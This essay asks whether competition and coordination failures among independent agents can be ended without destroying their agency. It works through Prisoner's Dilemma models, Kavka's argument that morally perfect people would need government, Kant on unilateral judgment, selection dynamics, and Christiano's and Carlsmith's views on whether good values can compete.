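# Can competition between independent agents be eliminated without eliminating their agency?

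## What it would mean to end a coordination failure

A coordination failure is a stable outcome that the agents involved could improve on together, but that none of them can improve on alone. Overfishing and arms races are examples. An "agent" here is anything that has aims and chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. People have proposed many remedies, including police forces, treaties and better morals. It is unclear whether independent agents could ever end such failures permanently or could only limit them, and how much independence they would have to give up in the attempt.

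The question in this form comes from Scott Alexander's (2014) blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which works through fourteen examples of what he calls multipolar traps. Fish farmers foul the lake they share because whoever installs a filter bears its whole cost and gets a fraction of the benefit. Garment makers who would like to pay better wages cannot, because cheaper rivals would drive them out of business. Parents take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and end up in the houses they would have had anyway. Countries arm themselves, and jurisdictions cut taxes and regulations to attract companies. Farming peoples displaced foragers who may well have lived better. The harsh cases also include a Prisoner's Dilemma, an auction in which people pay ten dollars for one dollar, a population of rats on an island, and cancer. Four milder cases ruin hardly anyone but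 waste a great deal: degrees that students take because employers ask for them, weak statistical practices in science, subsidies to corporations, and a Congress whose members each look after their own district.

Alexander sees one mechanism behind all fourteen traps. Agents competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and soon everyone has taken it. Their relative positions are then the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch*, a reply to the essay, concedes that many of the world's problems come from the way people respond to incentives. Alexander calls the mechanism Moloch, after the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and openly personifies the system to show how little of an agent it is. He writes that the opposite of a trap is a garden,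 and he hopes for a Gardener with power over the whole universe that could "kill Moloch dead".

Ending a coordination failure could mean several things. Two states may stop an arms race because each knows that if it resumed, the other would do so at once. They may admit inspectors so that neither has anything to gain by cheating, or become so friendly that neither would consider attacking the other. Each of these ends the current arms race, but none ensures that weapons developed in the next decade will not start another.

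### One game for the whole argument

A small game illustrates these differences with numbers. Rose and Bill each start with a payoff of 1. They choose simultaneously whether to give up that 1 so that the other gains 3. The table lists Rose's payoff first.

| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Rose keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. Rose and Bill come from a version about trade in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each owns a cap but would prefer the other's. If each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, the trade has the payoffs in the table.

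Rose is better off by 1 if she keeps, whatever Bill does. She gets 4 instead of 3 when he gives, and 1 instead of 0 when he keeps, so keeping *dominates* giving. The same holds for Bill, so both keep and each ends with 1. That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. If both gave, that would not be a Nash equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by keeping. The outcome where both keep is also *Pareto-inferior*, which means that another possible outcome, here 3 each, is better for at least one player and worse for none. The outcome where one player gets 4 and the other gets 0 may be unfair, but it is not Pareto-inferior, because every alternative leaves the player who has 4 with less.

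Talking it over does not help by itself. Rose and Bill would both agree to give, but the payoffs would be unchanged, so each would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement.

Some of Alexander's fourteen traps are Pareto-inferior only if the winners are left out of the count. The fish farmers could escape their trap without anyone losing, but abolishing subsidies would hurt the companies that receive them, and ending the dollar auction would hurt the auctioneer who sells a dollar for ten. Even if the losers in these cases coordinated, they would still have to override the people who benefit.

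### Competition without failure, failure without competition

Competition is rivalry in which one agent's gain reduces what others get or their chance of surviving. Competition and coordination failures can each occur without the other, so ending one would not necessarily end the other.

Suppose Rose and Bill compete for a fixed prize of 4, so that whatever one wins, the other loses. This zero-sum game is competition in its purest form. However bitterly they fight, no outcome is Pareto-inferior, because any change that helps one hurts the other. Most real contests are different because the contestants use up resources in competing. The territory that two states dispute may be fixed in size, but they also spend money on missiles, and Alexander puts military spending at 5 to 30 percent of large countries' budgets. That spending is the failure in an arms race, and the states could end it while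 still competing for the land.

In a game with no rivalry, two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A they get 2 each, if both choose B they get 1 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Suppose both already choose B, out of habit or because of some accident long ago. Whoever switches to A alone drops from 1 to 0, so both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, and they can stay there indefinitely while agreeing that A would be better.

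Whether they would stay is disputed. The political theorist Michael Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, holds that when everyone strictly prefers one equilibrium to all the others, it will be the outcome, and that such a game poses no collective action problem. This is surely right for two people in a room, but it looks much less certain for a million people who have been at B all their lives, each of whom has to believe that enough others will move at the same moment. Even in the two-person example Taylor gives, the choice that leads to the best outcome yields 4 if the other player joins in and 1 if not, while the alternative never yields less than 2, so a cautious player who is unsure of the other has a reason to stay put.

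Alexander's essay contains an extreme case of the kind of stability that Taylor sets aside. In an imaginary country, tradition requires every citizen to spend eight hours a day giving himself electric shocks, and to unite with the others to kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the arrangement but complies because they expect the rest to enforce it. No citizen gains anything from another's shocks, so there is no competition to abolish, and abolishing competition elsewhere would not stop the shocks.

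Some writers reserve "coordination failure" for situations of this kind, in which the better outcome would also have been stable. Others use the term more widely. Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls the Prisoner's Dilemma the canonical coordination failure, although the better outcome is not stable in a single round. The wider sense is more useful here, as long as we remember that the two kinds of failure respond to different remedies.

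### Four things that "ending" could mean

Suppose first that Rose and Bill play the giving game repeatedly, with no known last round. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the *discount factor*, is between 0 and 1. It can represent either the players' patience or the probability that there will be another round. Both players follow a rule called *grim trigger*, under which each gives until either player keeps, and then keeps in every later round.

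If Rose breaks the rule, she gains 1 at once but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Discounted to today, that loss is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). She has no reason to break the rule if this is at least 1, which is true when δ is at least 1/3. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, does the same calculation for a Prisoner's Dilemma with less to gain from cooperation and gets a threshold of 1/2. So two selfish players who are patient enough can keep giving forever without anyone enforcing the rule.

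The old outcome is still possible, though. If Bill always keeps, the best Rose can do is always keep as well, however patient they both are. Slantchev concludes that repetition never removes any equilibrium payoffs. It adds new ones, and far too many of them. According to results known as the folk theorems, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself if the others did their worst against it. Rose and Bill could settle into a pattern where they give three times in ten rounds, and the theory doesn't predict that they will do better.

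The possibility of the bad outcome helps sustain cooperation. Rose can believe Bill's threat to keep for ever only because, once both are keeping, neither gains by being the first to stop. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate this with games of fixed length. If a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, players can use the bad one as a punishment and so support cooperation in the earlier rounds. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so players have no other equilibrium to use as a punishment or reward. If Rose and Bill know that round 100 is the last, both keep in round 100. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect what follows, so they keep in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

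In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod ran tournaments among computer programs that played the game repeatedly. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It won again against sixty-three entrants who had all seen the earlier results. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it came only fourteenth of fifty in the later contest that most closely followed Axelrod's design. How well a conditional cooperator does depends on who else is playing, and among players who always cooperate, it soon cooperates too.

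Another drawback of grim trigger is that a single accidental lapse ends cooperation permanently. Under a milder rule, both players keep for one round after any lapse and then go back to giving. A lapse still gains 1 but now loses only 2δ, so the rule works when δ is at least 1/2. With two rounds of punishment, the threshold falls to about 0.37. Patient players can therefore forgive lapses and still sustain cooperation. But all of these rules *hold off* the failure rather than end it, because the bad outcome stays available, and if both players came to expect it, neither would have a reason to change course alone.

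A large enough fine on keeping counts as *removing the equilibrium*, because mutual keeping is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose anyone who keeps pays 1.5. Keeping against a giver then brings 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from giving. Keeping against a keeper brings −0.5, less than the 0 from giving. Any fine above 1 makes giving dominant, so both players give even if they meet only once and each expects the other to keep. Nobody ends up paying the fine.

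The fine counts only if it is certain enough. A fine of 2 that falls on offenders four times in ten costs them 0.8 on average, and keeping is again more profitable. Somebody also has to impose the fine. Suppose that is Bill's job, and that fining Rose costs him 0.5 and brings him nothing. When the round is over he has no reason to spend the money, and Rose can work this out in advance, so the fine does not deter her. Taylor raises this objection to every scheme of sanctions. Punishing free riders is itself a service to the whole group, and everyone would prefer somebody else to perform it, so a working system of punishment presupposes that the group has already solved another problem of the same sort. (Alexander grants as much about governments, whose members compete for jobs and status like everybody else.) If the enforcers do their duty only because they watch one another year after year,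 the equilibrium is gone for Rose and Bill, but only because the enforcers are holding off a similar one among themselves.

No fine is necessary if the players care enough about each other. Suppose each unit that Bill gets is worth w to Rose. Giving costs her 1 and brings him 3, so she gives whenever 3w is more than 1, which means a weight above 1/3. The threshold for patience is also 1/3, because both thresholds are the cost of the gift divided by its benefit. At a weight of 0.4, giving to a giver is worth 4.2 to her and keeping is worth 4. Giving to a keeper is worth 1.6, and keeping is worth 1.4. She wants to give in both cases, so nobody needs to watch her. We can call this *removing the conflict*. Taylor remarks that people who have taken a norm to heart in this way no longer have a problem to solve, though one may still want to know how they came to be like that. Caring doesn't help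 in the game of A and B, where the players' interests already coincide. It only makes moving to A alone worse for Rose.

None of these three measures prevents a new game from arising. Suppose a new machine lets each player turn 3 of its own into 5 for the other, and each starts with 3. If both give, they have 5 each. If both keep, they have 3 each, and a lone giver ends with nothing. The old fine of 1.5 is now too small, because keeping saves 3. A weight of 0.4 makes Bill's 5 worth only 2 to Rose, less than the 3 she would give up. Patience has to reach 3/5, where 1/3 was enough before. Arrangements that fully solved the first game fail in the second, even though nobody has become more selfish. Alexander worries about this, because his traps begin when an opportunity arises to trade a value for an advantage, and he sees technology as the creation of opportunities.

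Eliminating Moloch completely would mean *removing the source*, that is, making it impossible for such situations to arise. This requires far more than the other three. Whenever two agents can affect each other and helping leaves the helper worse off, they face a game like Rose and Bill's. Somebody would have to control which opportunities come into existence, or ensure that the agents already had the motives and mutual expectations to deal with whatever arose.

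### Who changes the game, and what the players have left

Taylor sorts remedies by whether they change the game, by which he means the players' possibilities, attitudes and beliefs. An internal solution changes none of these, while an external solution changes at least one. His main example of an internal solution is conditional giving in a repeated game. He regards internal solutions as basic because only they are complete in themselves. Every external solution depends on some other problem that people have already solved or are solving at the same time. Fines are external, and so are changes in the players' attitudes. The classification depends partly on what one counts as the game. If Rose and Bill meet every week anyway, their conditional giving is internal, but if a third person arranged the meetings to get them to cooperate, the solution is external because he changed their possibilities.

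Beliefs matter most where players are stuck at B. Someone who convinces each of them that the others will switch to A on Monday has provided an external solution without changing any payoffs. Taylor assigns this kind of work to political entrepreneurs, organisers who persuade people, track who is contributing and share that information. A sustains itself once everyone has switched, but B would too if people drifted back to it, so this is another way of holding off the coordination failure rather than ending it.

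External solutions range from centralized to decentralized, depending on how many members of the group take part in them. The state is near the centralized end, while communities whose members keep each other in line through gossip, ridicule and shaming are near the decentralized end. Alexander gives an example that combines both, in which a school punishes pupils who cheat and other pupils may shun the cheaters.

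How much a remedy reduces agency is a separate question from how centralized it is. Agency has at least three parts: choosing one's own actions, having ends of one's own, and being able to refuse or leave. A remedy can damage one of these and spare the rest. Under the fine, Rose wants what she always wanted, and she may still keep if she is willing to pay 1.5, though a fine of a thousand would leave her almost no real choice. Changing how much she cares about Bill leaves her free to act but alters her ends. If she came to care by getting to know him, it would be odd to say that she had lost anything, but if someone changed her without asking, her ends are no longer her own.

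The game changes if both players have a third option, to walk away, and each gets 2 if either takes it. Mutual keeping is no longer stable, since a player who expects the other to keep does better by leaving with 2 than by staying for 1. Both leaving is stable, but it gives each player 2 when they could have had 3. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes found that people earned more on average when they could decline to play. But exit can also do harm in a repeated game. A player who can take his 4 and find a new partner avoids punishment, and without that punishment the other players' patience can't sustain cooperation.

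The word "central" also needs care, because a central body can control agents, enforce a rule or guarantee a payment. Under central control, one body decides what the agents do. It orders Rose and Bill to give, or takes the caps and swaps them itself. A body that only enforces a rule leaves the decision to them but penalizes them for breaking it, and they may have written the rule themselves. A body that guarantees a payment, as in deposit insurance, may not need to punish anyone. Alexander does not separate these roles when he describes politics as a single trade-off between discoordination and tyranny. His own remedy for the two prisoners, a mob boss who shoots anyone who confesses, is enforcement, though it leaves them very little choice. A court that fines people 1.5 is just as central but leaves them much more. In practice, though, a body strong enough to make every fine certain may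 also be strong enough to start giving orders.

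## Would morally perfect people still come into conflict?

The philosopher Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, disagrees with James Madison, who wrote in *The Federalist*, the essays defending the new American constitution, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Kavka finds Madison's idea among Marxists, who expect the state to wither away, and among libertarians, who think its only job is to stop people violating one another's rights. The case of Rose and Bill also seems to support it, since they stopped needing a fine once each cared enough about what the other got. If Kavka is right, though, better morals could not end coordination failures, because having many separate agents would be enough to produce them.

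### Disputes without vice

Kavka's angels are morally perfect but have limited minds. Their moral systems cover every main area of moral concern but don't give a precise answer to every practical problem, so the angels can disagree about how far a principle extends or what it implies in a particular case. They can also disagree about the facts, because none of them knows everything.

Morally perfect people can also have conflicting interests. *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?* (Estlund, 2016) describes several people who each have a parent dying in pain, when there is only one dose of the medicine that would cure them. Each wants the dose for their own parent, and it is hard to see any vice in that. We could remove the conflict by making everyone care equally about all the parents, but few people would call that a moral improvement. Equal concern also wouldn't help in another of Estlund's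 examples, where two people both want a bridge over a river but cannot agree on how to build it.

Morally perfect people who agree about everything important still have to coordinate. For instance, they must all drive on the same side of the road, and either side would do. This is weaker evidence for government, because someone has to pick a side but the choice doesn't need to be enforced. Estlund points out that if a law requiring people to drive on the left lapsed, they could keep driving on the left.

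### Two villages and a dam

Suppose two villages, Upper and Lower, share a dam, and everyone in both counts every life equally. They can keep the reservoir at 8 metres or 10. At 8 metres the dam is safe, but the crops get too little water, and both villages expect this to cause two deaths a year. At 10 metres the crops get plenty of water, but the dam could burst and kill 500 people. Upper's engineers put the chance of a burst at 1 in 1,000 each year, or 0.5 expected deaths. Lower's engineers put it at 1 in 100, or 5 expected deaths. Upper therefore feels obliged to keep the water at 10 metres, and Lower to keep it at 8.

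Both villages can reach the sluices. If each insists on its own level, Upper's people close the sluices, Lower's people open them again, and the water is high half the time. Both villages expect the wear on the gates to cause another 0.5 deaths a year. They could instead toss a coin each year to choose the level.

| Expected deaths per year | Upper's estimate | Lower's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Water at 10 metres | 0.5 | 5 |
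| Water at 8 metres | 2 | 2 |
| Both insist | 1.75 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 1.25 | 3.5 |

If Lower insists, Upper does better by insisting too, since it expects 1.75 deaths instead of 2. If Lower would accept a coin toss, Upper also does better by insisting, because it then gets 10 metres for certain. The same reasoning holds for Lower, so both insist, and half a life a year is lost whichever village is right about the dam. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between people with no selfish motive. Caring about each other was enough for Rose and Bill, but these villages come into conflict because they disagree about one probability, even though each already gives the other's lives full weight.

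### Would good people accept an arbitrator?

Kavka argues that letting a neutral arbitrator choose the level would not always settle the dispute, because some angels will rank other values above reaching agreement and keeping promises. They will either refuse to promise to obey the arbitrator or break the promise when obeying threatens something they consider more important. If the arbitrator can force them to obey, Kavka says, they already have what amounts to a government. By "government" he means a body that claims legitimacy and has the power to enforce its decisions. Such a body need not decide everything people do.

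The table shows that if Lower loses the toss, keeping its word means accepting 5 expected deaths instead of the 4 it could have by fighting over the sluices. Lower will keep its word only if it thinks breaking it would be at least as bad as one death. For Upper, the threshold is a quarter of a death. Conscientious people could decide either to keep the promise or to break it.

Kavka also doubts that a willingness to compromise would last. He adapts three types from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*: compromisers, who always give way to reach a settlement; uncompromisers, who never do; and avengers, who compromise except with those who have refused them before. New members of the society may copy whoever has been most successful, which Kavka thinks they can do without acting immorally, since there is no single model of how an angel behaves.

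The payoffs of the giving game illustrate this if we read them as how much of what each angel thinks right gets done. If every pair plays six rounds, two avengers get 18 each and two uncompromisers get 6 each. An avenger who meets an uncompromiser gives once and then stops, and gets 5 while the uncompromiser gets 9. In a population of only these two types, avengers do better on average if they make up more than a tenth of it, and worse if they make up less. A society of avengers and a society of uncompromisers are therefore both stable. Kavka notes that a population might flip between them over the very long run, so avengers only delay the failure. For example, compromisers, who do just as well as avengers when no uncompromisers are around, could gradually become common and leave the society open to exploitation.

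Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, defend "ideal anarchism", the view that even a large society would need no state if its members had no moral flaws. They use the example of a camping trip, inspired by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, to argue that cooperation without a state is also more desirable in itself. In *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan sets out how much Kavka has to assume to show that morally perfect people, or "angels", would need a state. Angels must be morally permitted to fight over their disagreements, with no obligation to adopt a peaceful procedure. Outsiders must be permitted to stop the fight, and creating a state must be their best way to do it. Brennan can imagine this only in bizarre circumstances, such as a supervillain making 95% of people believe that everyone else is a murderer. He argues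 that angels would normally know that the others were angels too, and could resolve honest disagreements without force.

This seems right about much of the dam dispute. Lower knows that Upper's engineers are honest, so their estimate is evidence. If the villages pooled their records and both settled on a chance of 1 in 200, they would expect 2.5 deaths at 10 metres and both would choose 8. But careful people sometimes share everything they know and still disagree. Brennan then needs a duty to respect a fair procedure, and that duty must outweigh the deaths a village expects from the result. Kavka's angels need not recognise such a duty, and making it part of moral perfection would settle the argument by definition. Estlund takes a position in between, that people could have motives that kept the peace without sanctions, but moral perfection doesn't guarantee those motives.

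The villages could also take turns choosing the level each year, and go back to fighting over the sluices for good if either interferes. Let δ be the probability that they will still share the dam the following year. At the start of one of Upper's years, Lower expects 5 + 2δ deaths over the next two years if they take turns, and 4 + 4δ if they fight. The pattern then repeats, so Lower has no reason to interfere if δ is at least 1/2, and Upper has none if δ is at least 1/5. Both villages keep their aims and their access to the sluices, and nobody has to enforce the arrangement. But the fight would still be stable if it resumed, and a frightening crack in the wall could be enough to restart it.

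Freiman concedes that morally perfect people might have a use for government. In an interview on the podcast Free Thoughts about his book *Unequivocal Justice*, he accepts that just people could fail to provide a public good, such as clean air, if each will contribute only when the others do. They may simply not want others to exploit their efforts. But he argues that their government would have the same problem. Informed voting is also a contribution to the public good, and citizens who contribute only if others do will not study the candidates unless they expect everyone else to.

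This resembles Taylor's objection that punishing free riders is itself a public good. The objection is fair against anyone who compares imperfect markets with a perfect state, but it shows only that the state might also fail, not that people could manage without one. Setting up a government may also take less agreement than solving the problem without one. The villages would only have to agree on an engineer who keeps the sluices locked, not on the safe level. They would lose one decision but keep their opinions, aims and all their other choices, though the fighting could return if the engineer left.

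### Why Kant thought good people need law

Immanuel Kant argued that people need a common law however "good and right-loving" they are. Koltonski (2021), in *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law*, explains that the basic difficulty is the inequality created when one party imposes its own judgment on another, rather than the possibility of violence. Suppose two villages, Upper and Lower, disagree about how much risk Upper has a right to impose on Lower with a dam. If Upper acts on its own view, it treats that view as binding on both villages and Lower's view as binding on neither. Kant held that people are born equal in the sense that nobody may bind others to more than they can bind him to in return. Upper violates this equality even if Lower gives way peacefully and the dam never bursts.

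The philosopher David Enoch objects that Upper claims no special authority, since its reason for acting is that the high level is permissible, not that Upper believes it is. Koltonski answers with a baseball game that has no umpire. Astrid thinks a pitch was a ball, while Bashir thinks it was a strike, which would end the inning. Both have judged responsibly. If Bashir carries on as though the inning were over, he demands that Astrid accept this too. He may be right about the pitch, but he cannot hold her responsible for missing something that careful judgment would not have shown her, so his demand has no authority except his own. Chess players avoid this problem because any careful player can tell whether a move is legal. Baseball players need a way to settle the matter, and an umpire's call does this even when it is mistaken.

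On this view, a common authority protects agency. Each village loses the power to act on its own judgment of its rights, but it is also no longer subject to its neighbour's judgment. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, argues that a private association could not do this. Its members can transfer to it only the powers they have, and no private person has the power to settle a dispute for everyone else. That would rule out a purely voluntary arbitrator. Koltonski's account of games is less demanding, since he allows that players in a casual game can negotiate each disputed call. Two villages that both accept an arbitrator are rather like those players, at least until a third village that has not accepted the arbitrator settles downstream.

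### When many agents have no conflict

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams. Radner (2018) defines a *team* as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different actions and may have different information. Groves, in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), notes that standard team problems involve no incentive problem because there is no conflict of interest. If Upper and Lower were a team, a watchman who saw a crack in the dam would have no reason to hide it, and once everyone had the same information, they would all favour the same level. Their actions might still conflict until everyone heard the news, but better communication would completely solve this problem.

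Morally perfect people can still come into conflict. John Rawls wrote that an association of saints who agreed on a common ideal would have no disputes about justice. Estlund replies that the saints have no disputes because they share a single, clearly defined overriding aim, and that people can be morally flawless without sharing one. The two villages share an aim but have different beliefs about the dam.

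A team can settle on a worse outcome than it could reach. The players in the game of A and B have identical payoffs, yet both choosing B is stable. However, Radner showed in 1962 that in a class of team problems with smooth, strictly convex cost functions and no sequence of moves, a plan that no member can improve alone is the best plan for the whole team.

### Why small differences usually matter

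Outside a team, even slight differences usually make the outcome inefficient. *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey, working paper 1983, journal article 1986) proves this for games in which each player chooses from a continuous range and payoffs vary smoothly (with continuous second derivatives). The result holds for *generic* payoffs, meaning that an arbitrarily small change can turn any exceptional game into one where it holds, and sufficiently small further changes will not undo this. A generic game has finitely many Nash equilibria, and none is Pareto-efficient unless at least one player is at a *vertex*, an extreme point of the available choices, such as a gate fully open or fully shut.

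At an equilibrium away from the extremes, each player has already made the choice that is best for itself, given the other's choice. A tiny change from there barely lowers its own payoff, but usually helps or harms the other player noticeably. If each player moves slightly in the direction the other prefers, both gain.

Dubey illustrates this with a two-player example that fits the dam. Suppose each village has one gate, which it can set anywhere from 0 to 1. Upper thinks its own gate should be at 0.2 and Lower's at 0.6, while Lower thinks Upper's should be at 0.6 and its own at 0.2. Each village's loss is the squared distance between the actual settings and its ideal. Each sets its own gate to 0.2 and loses 0.16, because the other's gate is 0.4 away from where it thinks that gate should be. If both chose 0.4, each would lose only 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The equilibrium here would be efficient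 only if the villages agreed about at least one of the gates.

The theorem does not determine the size of the loss. If the villages' ideals differed by 0.04 on each gate instead of 0.4, the possible saving would be a hundredth as large. The theorem also does not rule out efficient equilibria in games with all-or-nothing choices. Both players choosing A is efficient, and it remains efficient under small changes in the payoffs because both players are at a vertex. Dubey extends the theorem to players who can randomize among a finite number of options. In that setting, generically, at least one player in an efficient equilibrium does not randomize.

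"Generic" also leaves out games that people might create on purpose, such as teams. Team members have identical payoffs, and a slight change to one member's payoffs would make them differ. If each village gave the other's loss, as the other estimates it, the same weight as its own, both would set their gates to 0.4 and the outcome would be efficient. The same rule would settle the original dispute, because the two estimates for 10 metres average 2.75 deaths, and both villages would choose 8 metres. But Upper would have to act on an estimate it believes is wrong, which demands more than the concern for the neighbours' lives that both villages had from the start.

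## Competition by selection among rats and among cells

The rats in Alexander's story compete without deciding to, unlike the two villages that fought over their dam. A few rats reach an island full of food, where they live at leisure and make art. Their descendants multiply until there are ten thousand, as many as the island can feed, and after that some of every generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its young die. The foragers never attack the artists or plan to replace them, but eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out within a few generations.

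Selection of this kind requires that the rats differ in how they live, that their young take after them, that some ways of living leave more surviving young than others, and that food is limited. Suppose that with enough food for everyone, the foragers would grow by 2% a generation and the artists by 1%. If hunger then kills both kinds at the same rate, the ratio of foragers to artists rises by a factor of 1.02/1.01 each generation. If foragers start as 1% of the population, this ratio rises from 1/99 to 1 in ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01), or about 466, generations, and foragers are then half the population. After as many generations again they are 99% of it, and after about 1,400 in all, only one rat in ten thousand is an artist.

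With unlimited food, the foragers would still make up half the population after 466 generations, but the artists would have multiplied a hundredfold by then. The artists' slower growth becomes a decline only because food is short. Inheritance matters just as much. If one young forager in a hundred took up art, the foragers' growth would drop from 2% to just under 1%, and they would never take over.

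Selection also undoes one of the remedies that worked for Rose and Bill, caring about each other. A rat that eats less so that its neighbours can eat more has fewer offspring, so whatever made it generous becomes rarer. Better motives last on the island only if they don't reduce reproduction, or if something protects the rats that have them.

### Could this happen to people?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His historical example is farming, which gets more food from a given area than foraging, so farmers outnumbered foragers when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, even though early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases. Jared Diamond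 called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

Competition could settle the future in two ways, according to Assadi. It could hold some practice in place indefinitely, or it could change what people value, so that even if they later gained control over events, they would choose differently from their ancestors. He thinks three things could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a large advantage of defence over attack, which would let people ignore their competitors. If we assume that competition decides everything when all three are missing, then

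P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who gives each condition an even chance, supposing the earlier ones have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 1/8 or more. To get it below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident of each condition in turn. (Both figures leave out the chance that humanity dies out first.)

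Assadi admits that many practices seem to survive despite being uncompetitive. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and they could gain economically by relaxing the rules. He suspects that this freedom to be uncompetitive is temporary. People are now far richer than subsistence requires, but if growth stops and population catches up, they may have nothing to spare. Technology has also been changing too fast for selection to work. A practice with an advantage of one percentage point needs hundreds of rounds to take over, and the conditions that made it advantageous usually disappear long before then. If technology stopped changing, selection would have enough time.

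### Copying the winners

A rat with enough foresight could avoid the problem by foraging as hard as the foragers and returning to art when the contest was over. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) named the general idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use and so need not fall behind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates it in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, with a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources and fight in exactly the same way, and they differ only in what they finally make. If this is right, winning does not depend on what an agent wants.

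Whether this strategy works depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep the old values and how long the contest lasts. Suppose that remembering art slows a rat's growth by one part in a million. After 10,000 generations, the ratio of patient artists to pure foragers has fallen by only 1%. But the losses compound, so any disadvantage is ruinous if the contest lasts long enough. The artists also need somewhere safe to make their art afterwards. Assadi points to the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whom farmers could not reach until ships improved. He adds that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. He is unsure whether people would give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future.

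The artists' descendants also have to stay patient. An agent that cares what its successors want must spend effort checking them, and a rival that doesn't care saves that effort. Carlsmith lists this among the ways Christiano's assumption could fail. Good agents may also refuse to win by lying or causing suffering, or may lose time reflecting on what they are doing.

Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, which he compares to a locust. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip maker might do that too if it had to keep up, but it would rather use the galaxy for paperclips and would welcome an agreement to slow down, which the locust has no reason to sign. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes races that every participant would like to slow from conflicts with agents who like the race, and he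 thinks Alexander's essay does not separate the two adequately.

This distinction limits what better coordination could achieve. If locusts take over, the result is not Pareto-inferior, because every alternative would leave the locusts with less of what they value. The same is true of the island if foragers care only about having young. The artists have lost a conflict, and no agreement could have made both sides better off. Carlsmith's answer is to stop such agents from arising or gaining power, perhaps by limiting reproduction, expansion and weapons. He finds this frightening but concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of it.

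He also admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he can search all possible values for the ones most likely to beat his own. One kind of agent need not win in the end, because competitive ability can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

### Is the competition fierce enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, argues that people who despair over Alexander's traps are treating the world as if it had *perfect competition*. This is a market with many sellers of identical goods, where anyone can enter, everyone has full information, and the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. A firm in such a market cannot afford to be generous, but few real markets are like this. Mowshowitz finds most of the fourteen traps much milder in practice. For example, most communities get most people to contribute, foragers never quite died out, and very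 few cells are cancerous.

These observations show that competition has not yet destroyed what people value, but they are weaker evidence about whether it eventually will. After 200 generations on the island, foragers are still only about 7% of the population, so a visitor would see art almost everywhere and might reasonably conclude that the artists were safe. Mowshowitz limits his argument to the shorter term and says that it would not hold against an extremely powerful optimiser, such as an artificial general intelligence.

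Mowshowitz's more damaging claim, which he says he has yet to justify, is that giving up everything of value is almost never even slightly more efficient. If rats that rest and make art forage better the next day, selection favours them over rats that only forage. Nobody can settle this for competition in general, because it depends on what each sacrifice gains the competitor.

Nintil's reply to Alexander puts more emphasis on people's motives, and suggests that niceness can triumph if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. If that means valuing other people's gains at 5% of one's own, it is not enough to make Alexander's fish farmers install filters unprompted. A filter costs a farm $300 a month and saves each of the thousand farms $1. At a weight of 5%, the owner values the filter at about $51, and he would need a weight of about 30% to install it. A little altruism could still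 help people set up and enforce rules, which Nintil also relies on.

Nintil is more convincing about the difference between companies and organisms. Evolution has no foresight, but people can see a shortage coming and prepare for it, and a firm can learn from a rival without first going bankrupt. Harmful practices can spread in the same way, though. If a firm discovers how to profit by polluting, others may copy it within a year.

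### Why relatives compete less

Selection has also produced some of the closest cooperation on Earth, inside bodies and insect colonies. The biologist Steven Frank explains how in a small model. Each member of a group has a level of selfishness z between 0 and 1, and the group's average is z̄. A member's fitness, meaning its success in leaving offspring, is

w = (z/z̄)(1 − z̄).

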